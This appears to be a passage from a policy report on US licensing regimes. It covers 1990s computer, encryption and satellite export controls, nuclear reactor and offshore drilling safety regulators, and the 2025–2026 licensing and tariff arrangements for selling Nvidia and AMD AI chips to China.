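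The law slowed the increases but did not stop any, and Congress could block one only by passing another law. The law also set no penalty for a poor report, and GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006. The 2002 justification said fast computers would be of little value to countries without experience of using them, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. Defense officials told GAO that the choice of 190,000 was driven by the market and by what the administration believed it could control. In 2006 the Defense Department called a full list of military uses impractical, but the administration's report did not ask Congress to change the requirement.

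Inspections were also weak. China decided when American officials could visit, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. Even when officials did visit, they could confirm where a computer was but seldom what it was calculating.

The 1997 law did preserve the licensing regime. In January 2001 the Clinton administration said it would have preferred to drop most hardware controls, but the law required it to keep using MTOPS for tiers 3 and 4. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal. The licence stayed in force for years after the officials who ran it had stopped believing in it, but it covered fewer and fewer machines.

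### Encryption

Encryption software was even harder to contain than a computer, since anyone could copy it. Its controls began much stricter and loosened faster.

Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. A company needed State's permission to export it, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on each decision. In practice the government set the threshold by key length. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible values, and so doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to break a 40-bit message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

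In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products, which had 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit ones, if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover a user's key. Clinton's order also declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and it exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability. This policy lasted barely three years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Later that year the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

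Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. A federal trial judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The panel objected that the rules let officials refuse permission to publish but lacked clear standards, firm deadlines and proper court review. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case therefore set no binding precedent, though a licence requirement for publishing an AI model's code would be open to the same challenge.

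By 1999 the government was under pressure to loosen its controls on encryption exports. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, online shops needed secure payments, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to lift the controls. In January 2000 Commerce let companies sell encryption of any key length to private buyers in almost every country after a single technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could put freely available source code online after sending officials a copy or its web address.

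Companies still needed a licence to sell more specialised products to most foreign governments, and could not sell to countries on the American terrorism list. They also had to submit new products for review and report many of their sales, so the government still learned what they were selling even though it had largely stopped refusing exports of ordinary commercial products. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the munitions list.

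### Satellites

Satellite controls at first changed in the same way as encryption controls. In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which gave more weight to trade. The industry wanted the change, partly because launches on Chinese rockets were cheap.

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral, an American company, crashed just after take-off. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes reviewed China's investigation of the crash, and their findings reached China without a licence. This raised concerns that advice on making a launch rocket reliable could also improve a missile. The press reported the affair in 1998. It also reported that Clinton had approved another Loral launch during the criminal investigation, and that Loral's chairman was a large donor to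 the Democratic Party. The White House denied any connection between the donations and the approval.

The House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. The committee also looked into computers, and judged that China had been using fast ones for nuclear weapons work. In October 1998, before the committee reported, Congress ordered commercial satellites and their parts back onto the munitions list from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. The move to Commerce had not caused the lapse that Congress was reacting to, because the crash review took place before the move took effect.

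The new rule required manufacturers to get the State Department's permission even to sell ordinary components to allies. American-built communications satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets after 1999. But European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of American parts, and American suppliers lost a sale when China bought one from Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, and launched it in 2007.

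The law's cost to the industry is disputed. Its critics most often quoted a fall in the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing from 73% in 1995 to about 25% a decade later. Another industry series, based on revenue, shows a smaller fall, from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40%. Neither isolates the effect of the licence. The 1990s figures include large orders for American satellite-phone networks, some of which soon went bankrupt, and demand slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000. European manufacturers were also merging and improving. The advertisements for satellites without American parts are better evidence that the rule drove buyers away, but they don't show how many.

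In 2012 the Defense and State Departments advised that most communications satellites could safely be taken off the munitions list. A January 2013 law gave the president back the power to remove them but still barred exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The Commerce Department took over most of the licensing in November 2014, almost sixteen years after Congress had taken it away from the department.

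### Who could change the rule

The satellite rule outlasted the others mainly because only Congress could relax it. A president could raise a computer threshold by announcing the change and waiting a short time, and could rewrite the encryption rules without Congress. Satellite makers had to persuade both houses to revisit a rule that began with a scandal over help for Chinese missile development, and few members had much to gain from leading that effort. The rule therefore stayed in place even when officials thought it was doing harm. American rules on exporting AI chips, which have also used performance thresholds since 2022, began as executive regulations, as the computer rules did.

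Within the computer regime, the rules about buyers lasted better than the rules about speed. Every revision kept the embargo on tier 4 and the government's power to block exports of computers of any speed to foreign weapons programmes. Faster chips gave no reason to relax either, though both depended on knowing who the buyer really was.

A formula for raising the thresholds might have spared presidents the repeated decisions. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. In 1999 the White House said it wanted a method that did not rely on "ad hoc judgements", but successive administrations kept choosing each level themselves. Indexing would have kept office computers exempt from licensing and made each change harder to lobby for. But the computing power a weapons designer needs doesn't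 rise with the speed of office computers. In 2001 the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's designers. The threshold for civilian users in China had passed that figure in 1999 and the threshold for military users in 2000, and a formula tied to ordinary chips would have passed it at about the same time.

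## Safety licences for reactors and offshore wells

Licences for nuclear reactors and offshore oil wells are meant to prevent rare but very damaging accidents. In each industry, the United States at first had permits issued by an agency that also wanted the industry to grow. Congress ended that arrangement for reactors in 1974, and the Interior Department ended it for offshore wells after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. In July 2026 the department put most of the old offshore agency back together. The reactor regulator is still separate by law, but the White House has gained much more control over it since 2025.

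### From application to operating reactor

A company that wants to build a power reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners are presidential appointees. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the company needs a permit to build the plant and a licence to run it. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence that covers both. An application for a combined licence goes through these steps.

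1. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review.
2. They assess the design, the site and the environmental effects, and question the company about them.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives the commission its own opinion.
4. Opponents can contest specific issues at a hearing.
5. The NRC refuses the licence or grants it, usually with conditions.
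6. Inspectors follow the construction, and the company may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the plant meets criteria in the licence.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first licenses a reactor to operate for up to 40 years, and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. In January 2022 it rejected an application from Oklo, a small-reactor developer then chaired by Sam Altman, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

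### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission issued reactor licences until 1975. The 1954 act required it both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from the dangers. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its assumptions about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Critics argued that an agency that had spent years persuading utilities to buy reactors could not judge the reactors impartially.

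The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its licensing work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its promotion of nuclear power went to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive, but President Nixon had also asked during the oil crisis for an agency that would license reactors faster.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept old attitudes from its predecessor after the split. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the flow of cooling water. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC stopped granting operating licences for about a year, then required better training, improved control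 rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area.

After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns, the NRC ordered plants to keep portable equipment that could cool a reactor during a long power failure. But in January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop from the final rule a requirement that plants protect that equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes that new studies had found possible.

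The NRC has also hesitated to impose costs on a plant that was already running. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers later found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, down to a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and no revenue at stake, but this separation had not removed the temptation Kydland and Prescott described to go easy on a project once the money has been spent.

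### How licensees pay for the NRC

The NRC charges by the hour for reviews and inspections, and each operating reactor also pays an annual fee towards general costs. A 2019 law requires the agency to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding some activities, through these fees and caps the annual fees for reactors, according to Electricity Forum's *US nuclear innovation act becomes law*. In recent years, fees have covered more than four-fifths of the agency's budget of just under $1 billion.

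Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) budget, and fees replace taxpayers' money within it, so the NRC cannot increase its budget by charging more. An applicant owes the hourly fee whether or not the NRC approves the application, whereas a regulator funded by a share of sales would collect money only from products it approved. Reactor owners also don't choose the commissioners, unlike dentists in North Carolina, who fund and elect their own licensing board.

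The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review is expensive for them. At $300 an hour, a review that takes 100,000 hours costs $30 million. If fees are capped at $24 million, the NRC cannot bill for the last 20,000 hours. President Trump ordered caps of this kind in 2025, and POWER Magazine describes them as a way to enforce his licensing deadlines. A cap discourages waste, but it also penalises the NRC for spending longer on a difficult safety question.

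### Pressure for speed, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties, and President Biden signed it on 9 July. The law called for more efficient licensing (Congressional Research Service, 2026), cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors, and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. Congress had separated nuclear regulation from promotion fifty years earlier, and it was now asking the regulator to consider the benefits of nuclear power.

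AI companies soon became customers for nuclear developers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, to match the power used by its data centres. Google and Amazon backed new reactor designs a month later.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. The NRC changed its review schedules to match, effective the same day. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order also required the agency to completely revise its regulations, with proposals within nine months and final rules within 18, by 23 November 2026. The new rules were likely to align with a White House goal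 of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, up from about 100 now, according to Domínguez, Camacho and Allen (2026) in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhaul*.

Three weeks later the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The 1974 act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said the president had fired him without cause. The Supreme Court later ruled in Trump v. Slaughter, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies.

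The other orders opened routes to build reactors without an NRC licence. The Department of Energy would approve test reactors under its own authority, and the Army would put a reactor on a military base. One order also required the Department of Energy to find sites for reactors that could power AI data centres at its facilities. In August 2025 the department chose 11 test projects, including some from Oklo.

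An approval from the Energy Department can later help a company obtain a commercial licence. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, applicants may cite earlier approvals by the Energy Department or the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) as evidence that a design is safe, but they must explain any differences in design, site or hazards. According to the NRC, the executive order had gone further and said that the NRC should not revisit risks those departments had already addressed. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that, after receiving 136 comments, the NRC made clear that applicants must still meet all its requirements.

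Using existing test data saves work and may give the NRC better evidence than calculations alone. But the Energy Department inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power. If NRC staff defer to the department's approvals, an agency charged with getting reactors built will again be judging their safety. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's draft *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act of 2026* (2026) would also amend the section of the 1974 act that covers NRC licensing of Energy Department facilities.

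### Which new rules are final

In March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the NRC expected to meet the November deadline, but it missed it. By early December it had finished several rules on procedure, hearings and fees, while its main revisions of the safety rules were still proposals. The table is based on the NRC's own announcements and the schedule in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

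| Subject of the rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules of practice and procedure | Final, November 2025 |
| Removal of requirements judged outdated | Final, January 2026; part on aircraft impacts, April 2026 |
| Part 53, an alternative licensing framework for new designs | Final, March 2026 (begun before the order) |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, April 2026 |
| Fees, including caps | Final, June 2026 |
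| Use of Energy and War Department approvals | Final, October 2026 |
| Time limits for contested hearings | Final, October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 |
| Security | Proposed; final rule due January 2027 |
| Microreactors | Proposed; final rule due January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed; final rule due February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule due February 2027 |
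| Reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | Proposed; final rule due February 2027 |

The last of these is a 553-page proposal. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

White House supervision has added time to NRC rulemaking. Since February 2025 the NRC has had to submit its significant rules to the president's budget office for review. Each review takes 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), and a rule may need one before public comment and another after.

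Congress also passed a permitting law, which the president signed on 3 December. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) presents it as a way to speed up permits. The law contains four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*. One aims to end the hearings that the NRC had to hold for some permits even when nobody objected. Another lets the NRC pay its senior managers more, and a third requires the Energy Department to publish its decisions on reactors.

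### The case that licensing was too slow

According to Executive Order 14300, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted a design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. It said the application had cost more than $500 million. Contested hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), partly because they waited for staff to finish the technical review. Under the new rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts a hearing as soon as it accepts an issue for argument, and aims to finish most cases in about a year.

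Representative Kim Schrier, a Democrat, said that mandatory hearings had delayed three advanced-reactor applications that nobody opposed. Delay also reduces safety, because coal and gas plants that keep running in place of a reactor pollute the air.

But licensing explains only part of the long gap in construction. The two reactors in the order's count, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, needed about four years of review for their combined licence. Their owners then took about 12 more years to finish both, at more than twice the expected cost. Utilities had also cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose.

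The NRC has shown that it can work faster without weakening its safety standards. In December 2025 it finished its safety evaluation of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. It had not yet finalised any major change to its reactor rules. This supports the complaint that earlier reviews were needlessly slow, but it weakens the argument that the safety rules had to change.

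### The case that independence is being lost

Critics of the changes at the NRC worry less about deadlines than about who controls its licensing decisions. The NRC can meet an 18-month deadline by refusing a licence, but a commissioner who votes to refuse one can now be fired. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat, told a House hearing in July 2026 that his party's support for nuclear bills would "evaporate" if the administration fired or threatened another commissioner. Representative Robert Menendez said that an Energy Department official who led cost-cutting there had described the goal as making the NRC a "rubber stamp". He also said that more than 400 career staff had left the NRC since January 2025, with safety teams among the hardest hit.

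The sharpest disagreement at that hearing was over the advisory committee. A Republican bill would have let it review applications only when the NRC asked. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez answered that the committee had found two safety problems on its own initiative. They were a weakness in the cooling of NuScale's reactor and corrosion in Hermes 2, a reactor that the developer Kairos plans to build in Tennessee. Google has arranged to use electricity from Hermes 2 for its data centres.

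The House passed the bill in November, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, but it was not one of the four in the December law. By then the NRC had announced a rule that focuses its advisory committee on new designs and major safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the advisory committee's chairman supported the rule. The NRC used a shortened procedure meant for changes it considers uncontroversial, although the subject had divided Congress four months earlier.

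The NRC says the new hearing rule does not change the standards applicants must meet. That is a fair defence of the rule, but the unfinished proposals on radiation, security and siting do deal with those standards. The dismissal and the ruling that allows others like it are the strongest evidence of lost independence. A future president could use the same power to demand more caution, so the ruling makes the licence less predictable for developers too.

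### Royalties and safety at the Minerals Management Service

A company that wants to drill in American federal waters buys a lease at auction. It pays rent on the lease and a royalty on whatever it produces. It also needs approval for its exploration plan and a permit for each well. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, an agency of the Interior Department, sold the leases, collected the money, approved the wells and inspected the rigs.

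A royalty is a share of revenue, so the government earns nothing from it until oil flows. From 2008 the rate on new deepwater leases was 18.75%. If a field produces 100,000 barrels a day and oil sells for $80 a barrel, the royalty is $1.5 million a day. A safety review that delays production by a month postpones $45 million of income. Because the oil stays in the ground, the government can collect the money later, but perhaps under a different administration.

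On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In January 2011 the national commission that investigated the spill concluded that the Minerals Management Service's incentive to promote drilling had always conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe, and that revenue had become the dominant aim. The commission also blamed presidents and members of Congress, who had welcomed the income without giving the regulators enough money or expertise.

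One of the commission's examples was a rule the agency considered in 1991 that would require every operator to have a formal system for managing safety. The industry resisted, and the agency relied on voluntary systems until it adopted the rule in October 2010, six months after the blowout. The agency's rules also did not require the pressure test that the crew misread on the day of the accident.

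### Dividing the agency and reuniting it

The Interior Department began to break up the Minerals Management Service in May 2010, before the commission had reported. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold leases and reviewed plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued drilling permits and inspected rigs.

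The commission had asked Congress for stronger protection. It wanted an independent safety agency within the department, led by a director with a fixed term, and regulation funded by fees on the industry. Congress never passed such a law, so the division depended on an order from the interior secretary that a later secretary could replace.

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would combine its offshore leasing and safety bureaus (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE*). Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation into whether the merger meant "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Two days later, on 10 July, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration. People who had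 investigated the old regulator were warning of trouble for safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

The new Marine Minerals Administration sells leases, issues permits and enforces safety rules, but it doesn't collect royalties. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The department argues that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers and computer systems, and that a single agency can use its experts more effectively. The duplication had real costs, since assessing a lease and inspecting a well require much of the same knowledge.

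The department is less convincing about the history. In its order, it says reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures rather than the way the Minerals Management Service was organised. The national commission did blame BP and its contractors for poor management, but it also called the root causes systemic and said a similar disaster could recur unless both industry practice and government policy changed.

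The order also says that the safety rules adopted after the spill remain in full force. Within a month the department proposed easing the rules for Arctic drilling, the administration's second attempt to do so (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). In late August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Officials can lawfully take such jobs, but a regulator who may soon work for the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

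### Keeping promotion and revenue away from safety decisions

Neither case proves that separating the agencies prevented accidents. Three Mile Island happened four years after the NRC opened, and Deepwater Horizon happened after a combined agency had overseen offshore drilling for 28 years. Major accidents are too rare to support a comparison. Individual decisions, such as the long delay over offshore safety management, are better evidence. At Davis-Besse, a separate regulator made the same kind of mistake.

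Separating safety decisions from revenue collection seems easier than separating them from promotion of the industry. An office can collect royalties without knowing much about wells, so the Interior Department could merge its leasing and safety bureaus and still keep its revenue office separate. Separating safety from leasing requires two groups of experts who study the same sites, which each new administration can call wasteful. Even a separate revenue office only partly protects safety decisions, because it answers to the same interior secretary as the officials who issue permits.

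The offshore split lasted less than 15 years and ended with one signature. The NRC's separation from the Energy Department has lasted more than 50 years because Congress wrote it into law. The same law limited a president's power to dismiss commissioners, but that limit did not hold up in court, even though Congress left the text unchanged. The NRC's other protections against presidential pressure, including its advisory committee and its control over its own rules, have turned out to depend partly on executive orders and on the commissioners' decisions.

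## American licences to sell AI chips to China

The United States has required export licences for its most advanced AI chips since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, sell China a chip that the rules had effectively barred, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Congress had not changed the law, but the executive branch wrote the chip rules and can change them, as it could the computer thresholds of the 1990s.

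### How a chip licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences to sell AI chips to China under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS claims authority over the chips because they depend on American technology, even though factories in Taiwan make most of them.

1. The exporter compares the chip's performance with the published thresholds, and checks the destination, the buyer and the buyer's parent company.
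2. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which charges nothing.
3. BIS shares the application with the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which can object. Senior officials settle disagreements.
4. BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions.

The regulations also set the policy for reviewing licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Some lawyers say this effectively bars exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, reviewers weigh each sale on its merits. BIS can therefore open a market by switching from the first policy to the second, without changing which chips need a licence.

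The October 2022 rule applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping connection speed from the test. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP):

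TPP = R × b

Here R is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exports to China needed a licence if the chip's TPP was 4,800 or more, or at a lower TPP if its performance was high for its area. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory, which made it useful for running finished AI models.

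### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, the numbers set by training. The rule would have required licences for chips almost everywhere. Close allies would have had nearly free access, while most other countries would have had quotas, in many cases equal to about 50,000 leading chips by the end of 2027. China would have stayed under a presumption of denial.

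Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. It promised a replacement but did not fully define one. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so exporters had to guess for 18 months which parts still applied.

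### The H20 and the 15% payment

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock. In July Nvidia and its competitor AMD said Washington would let them resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of negotiations to obtain rare earths from China, according to the news report *Nvidia, AMD Forced to Pay US 15% of China AI Chip Sales*.

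Nvidia and AMD's agreement to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed AI chip sales to China became public in August, and Trump said he had originally wanted 20%, as Newsday reported. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, called the deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that the government should not allow H20 sales if they were a security risk, and had no reason to penalise them if they were not.

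Security risk comes in degrees, so the dilemma is slightly too simple. A government might reasonably charge for a small risk, much as it taxes pollution it does not ban. But such a charge should reflect an estimate of the harm, and Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, set this one by bargaining. The payment also did not change what Chinese buyers could do with the chips.

### The H200 and the new review policy

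The H200, which Trump approved for sale in December 2025, has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided the exporter makes several certifications.

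- American customers have enough supply, and Chinese orders will not delay theirs or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample of the chips before they leave for China.

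The second condition caps the number of H200s Nvidia can deliver to China at half the number it has shipped to American users, so the cap rises with American sales. To deliver 580,000 to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.16 million to American users. The condition helps keep the United States ahead, but it does not limit what China could do with the chips it gets.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. The rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual procedure. A later administration could reverse the policy just as quickly.

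Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a bureau press release. He said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology companies. Lutnick had argued in 2025 that the United States gains if Chinese companies build on American chips and software, as long as it withholds the best chips. This is a serious argument, since switching would be expensive for a company that has written its software for Nvidia chips. But it works only if China is willing to depend on American technology.

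### How the government collects 25%

The 15% payment had no published legal basis. For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the licensing rule and the tariff work together.

1. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan and brings them into the United States, because BIS requires testing there.
2. American customs officers charge 25% of the chips' value when they enter the country.
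3. The chips pass the test and go on to China under a BIS licence.

Importers don't pay the tariff on chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies or most other domestic uses. It also applies only within two narrow bands of total processing performance (TPP): 14,000 to 17,500, which covers the H200, and 20,800 to 21,100, which covers AMD's MI325X. American law often lets companies reclaim the duty on goods they re-export. That would have cancelled the payment, so the president's proclamation rules out refunds.

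Trump (2026) justified the tariff on other grounds in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. He said that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, that relying on imports threatens national security, and that the tariff would encourage domestic production. But nearly every chip that Americans import for their own use is exempt, so the tariff does little to discourage the imports he called a threat.

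### The legal objections

The Export Control Reform Act provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a percentage of sales is a fee, and that collecting it at customs rather than at the Bureau of Industry and Security does not make it lawful. The Congressional Research Service calls the question debatable and knows of no court ruling on the fee ban. Supporters of the tariff can reply that it might apply to some chips imported for domestic use and would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China, though few chips seem likely to fall into either group.

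The tariff also needs its own legal basis. Section 232 of a 1962 trade act lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this can include charging licence fees on imports. In February 2026 the court held that a different law did not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does. However, this tariff may not adjust imports at all, since the chips probably would not enter the country if BIS did not require the test. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a critic could describe the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

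The Constitution adds an obstacle that Congress cannot remove. Its Export Clause forbids federal taxes and duties on exports. The Supreme Court has used the clause to strike down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports, but has allowed a general tax on the income of an exporting company. The objection was weaker against the 15% payment on H20s, because those chips could go straight from Taiwan to China. H200s now pass through the United States, which lets the government charge an import tariff but also makes the chips American exports.

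The Export Clause permits a user fee that roughly matches the cost of a government service. Testing a chip costs about the same whether it sells for $3,000 or $30,000, but a 25% charge rises from $750 to $7,500. The administration does not appear to have called the tariff a user fee.

Someone with a legal right to sue must still bring a case. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to, because they could lose their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see its records. Dong, who works for a group that litigates over the safety of new technologies, lists other possible plaintiffs, including American AI companies whose Chinese competitors would get better chips, cloud providers that would lose Chinese customers, and states that collect less corporate tax when the payment reduces Nvidia's profits.

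These plaintiffs would need to make opposite assumptions about whether the sales would continue without the payment. An AI company would have to show that they would stop, because the government granted the licences because of the payment. A state would have to show that they would continue, since otherwise Nvidia would earn less and pay the state even less tax. Trump's remarks help the AI company. He said that if he allowed the H20 sales, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something".

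### The licence files

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish records of them. According to the committee (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s.

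BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, though it added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. BIS issued the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, starting before the new review policy took effect.

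BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, so the licence was not yet a formality. But that share is hard to interpret, because companies may request more than they expect to sell, and unapproved applications may still be pending. The strongest evidence that the licence had weakened is that BIS approved some of the largest orders for companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's armed forces. Export controls on China exist largely to keep useful technology from those forces.

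### Why few chips reached China

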